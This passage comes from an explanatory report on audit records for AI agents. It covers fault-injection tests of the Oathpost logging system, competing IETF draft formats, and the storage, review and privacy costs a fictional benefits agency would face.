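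To check that the program could detect missing records, Shaw weakened the system by letting the database confirm each record before it was safely on disk, then killed the database in five more runs. This time the chains lost 7 decisions that the program had already received, at least one in each run. Every chain still passed its integrity checks.

The main test recorded no losses, but this doesn't prove that losses are impossible. Shaw warns against treating the 125,112 decisions as independent trials, because the danger is concentrated in the moments around each fault. Most faults had only five runs. Five runs without a loss are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a fault that causes a loss up to 45% of the time.

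All the tests ran on one Windows laptop that was also in ordinary use. Shaw built both the software and the program that checked it. He did not test power cuts, several faults at once or a dishonest administrator. In the exported chains, up to several hundred of the newest records at a time had no signed checkpoint yet, so an administrator could have deleted them unnoticed. The tests also cover only actions that pass through Oathpost. If an agent has another route to the payment system, even a perfect chain will not record what the agent does through that route.

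### Recorded does not mean carried out

The faults also caused the opposite problem. In 287 cases, the chain contained a decision that never reached the program that had requested it. Another 4,548 decisions arrived more than two seconds after the request, when Oathpost's client software, which carries the agent's requests, would have stopped waiting. An auditor who counted every recorded permission as an action would count some actions that never happened.

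If the client receives no answer, a setting determines whether it refuses the action or runs it and notes that there was no decision. In a further test of 17,810 calls, every action that ran under the stricter setting had a recorded permission. Under the looser setting, 65 actions had both a note that there was no decision and a decision that arrived late.

Oathpost uses the looser setting by default, and Shaw recommends the stricter one for agents whose actions Oathpost is supposed to control. For a benefits agency, the right choice depends on the action. Refusing to hold a payment during a database failure does little harm, but refusing to release one could leave a tenant without rent money. The agency would need a manual way to release payments during a failure.

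A record that an action ran doesn't prove its result. Palia and colleagues give the example of an agent that reports having issued a refund. The log of the agent's request and the reply is better evidence than the agent's report, but only the account ledger shows whether the money moved.

### Draft internet standards

These records have no agreed format. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, hosts several competing drafts. They expire after six months and carry a warning to cite them only as "work in progress".

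The August revision of Sharif (2026), *Agent Audit Trail*, requires 12 fields in each record, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. Another required field shows whether the record was written before, during or after the action, because a log written afterwards can't prove that a policy check came first. For high-risk systems under the AI Act, a record must precede any action that changes something outside the agent, such as a database entry.

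The draft makes the fields for the underlying model and for human intervention optional, so the agency could follow it and still leave out much of what the claimant needs. The draft also has no separate field for the risk assessment that covered the system, so the agency would have to add that link itself.

Other proposals differ in what they record. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) focuses on the agent's conversations. A draft on decision records, hosted by the IETF (2026), favours recording the decision over the action, because a log of actions omits any action that was permitted but never taken. A record of the decision would help a claimant whose payment a caseworker approved but the agency never sent. According to Shaw, the drafts also differ on what should happen when recording fails. Some would block the action, while another would generally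 let it proceed if the software is only observing.

In May 2026, people from Ericsson, Microsoft and elsewhere proposed a joint effort to develop a common way to record who started an action and under whose authority. Kühlewind (2026) set out the proposal in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. The request's history shows that the IETF declined it on 6 July. In November, Shaw described AUDIT as not yet a working group, the kind of body that normally develops an IETF standard. By then, Sharif's draft had reached revision 11 but was still an individual submission. An agency that buys a system now should therefore write the record fields it needs into the contract.

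### What the records cost

Speed is unlikely to be a problem for the fictional agency. Saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision on Shaw's laptop, and one organisation could typically get 58.5 decisions a second without long delays. At that rate the agency could process all 100,000 claims in under half an hour. A slow database connection would matter more. When Shaw added a tenth of a second to each exchange with the database, the rate fell to about one decision a second, at which the claims would take about 25 hours.

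Full storage is a different risk, because software that cannot act without a record stops when it has nowhere to write one. Shaw's system rejected every request until someone freed space. An alarm well before the disk fills would be a simple safeguard.

Reading full traces would take far more resources than storing them. Huo and colleagues note that the trace of a long agent task can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is roughly 400 kilobytes of text. If all 2,780 of the agency's reviews in a year produced traces that long, they would take up about 1.1 gigabytes. Reading them at five hours each would occupy about seven full-time staff, and the agency had only five caseworkers in March 2028.

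Privacy is a harder problem because the claimant's record contains a stranger's wages, so the agency can't simply send her a copy. It could show her the employer's name and the matched fields and hide the amounts. Sharif's draft avoids storing personal data by keeping a hash of the inputs, and lets an organisation delete a record's contents without breaking the chain. But nobody can read the inputs from a hash, so the claimant could use it only to confirm that a surviving copy of the wage record is the one the system used. Hashing is also weak protection for predictable data. Someone who has a hash of only a birth date can find the date by trying the roughly 36,500 dates in a century.

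The agency could keep a short record like the one in the table for as long as it can reopen a claim, and delete the full trace sooner. It would lose some detail about how an agent reached its decision, but its old files would contain fewer people's data.

Palia and colleagues warn that their own reporting form could become "compliance theater" if organisations reward people for filling it in. The same could happen to decision records. The claimant's record contained an untested version, a blank identifier and a 40-second review, but this didn't help her in March because nobody checked the record.

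Software can catch some of these problems automatically. It could alert a manager whenever the version in a record differs from the version in the assessment, or block a caseworker from upholding a flag while the false-match check is blank. To find the other problems, a reviewer could read 50 randomly chosen records a month and try to reconstruct each decision. If one record in ten lacked something essential, a sample of 50 would miss the problem only about once in 200 times.
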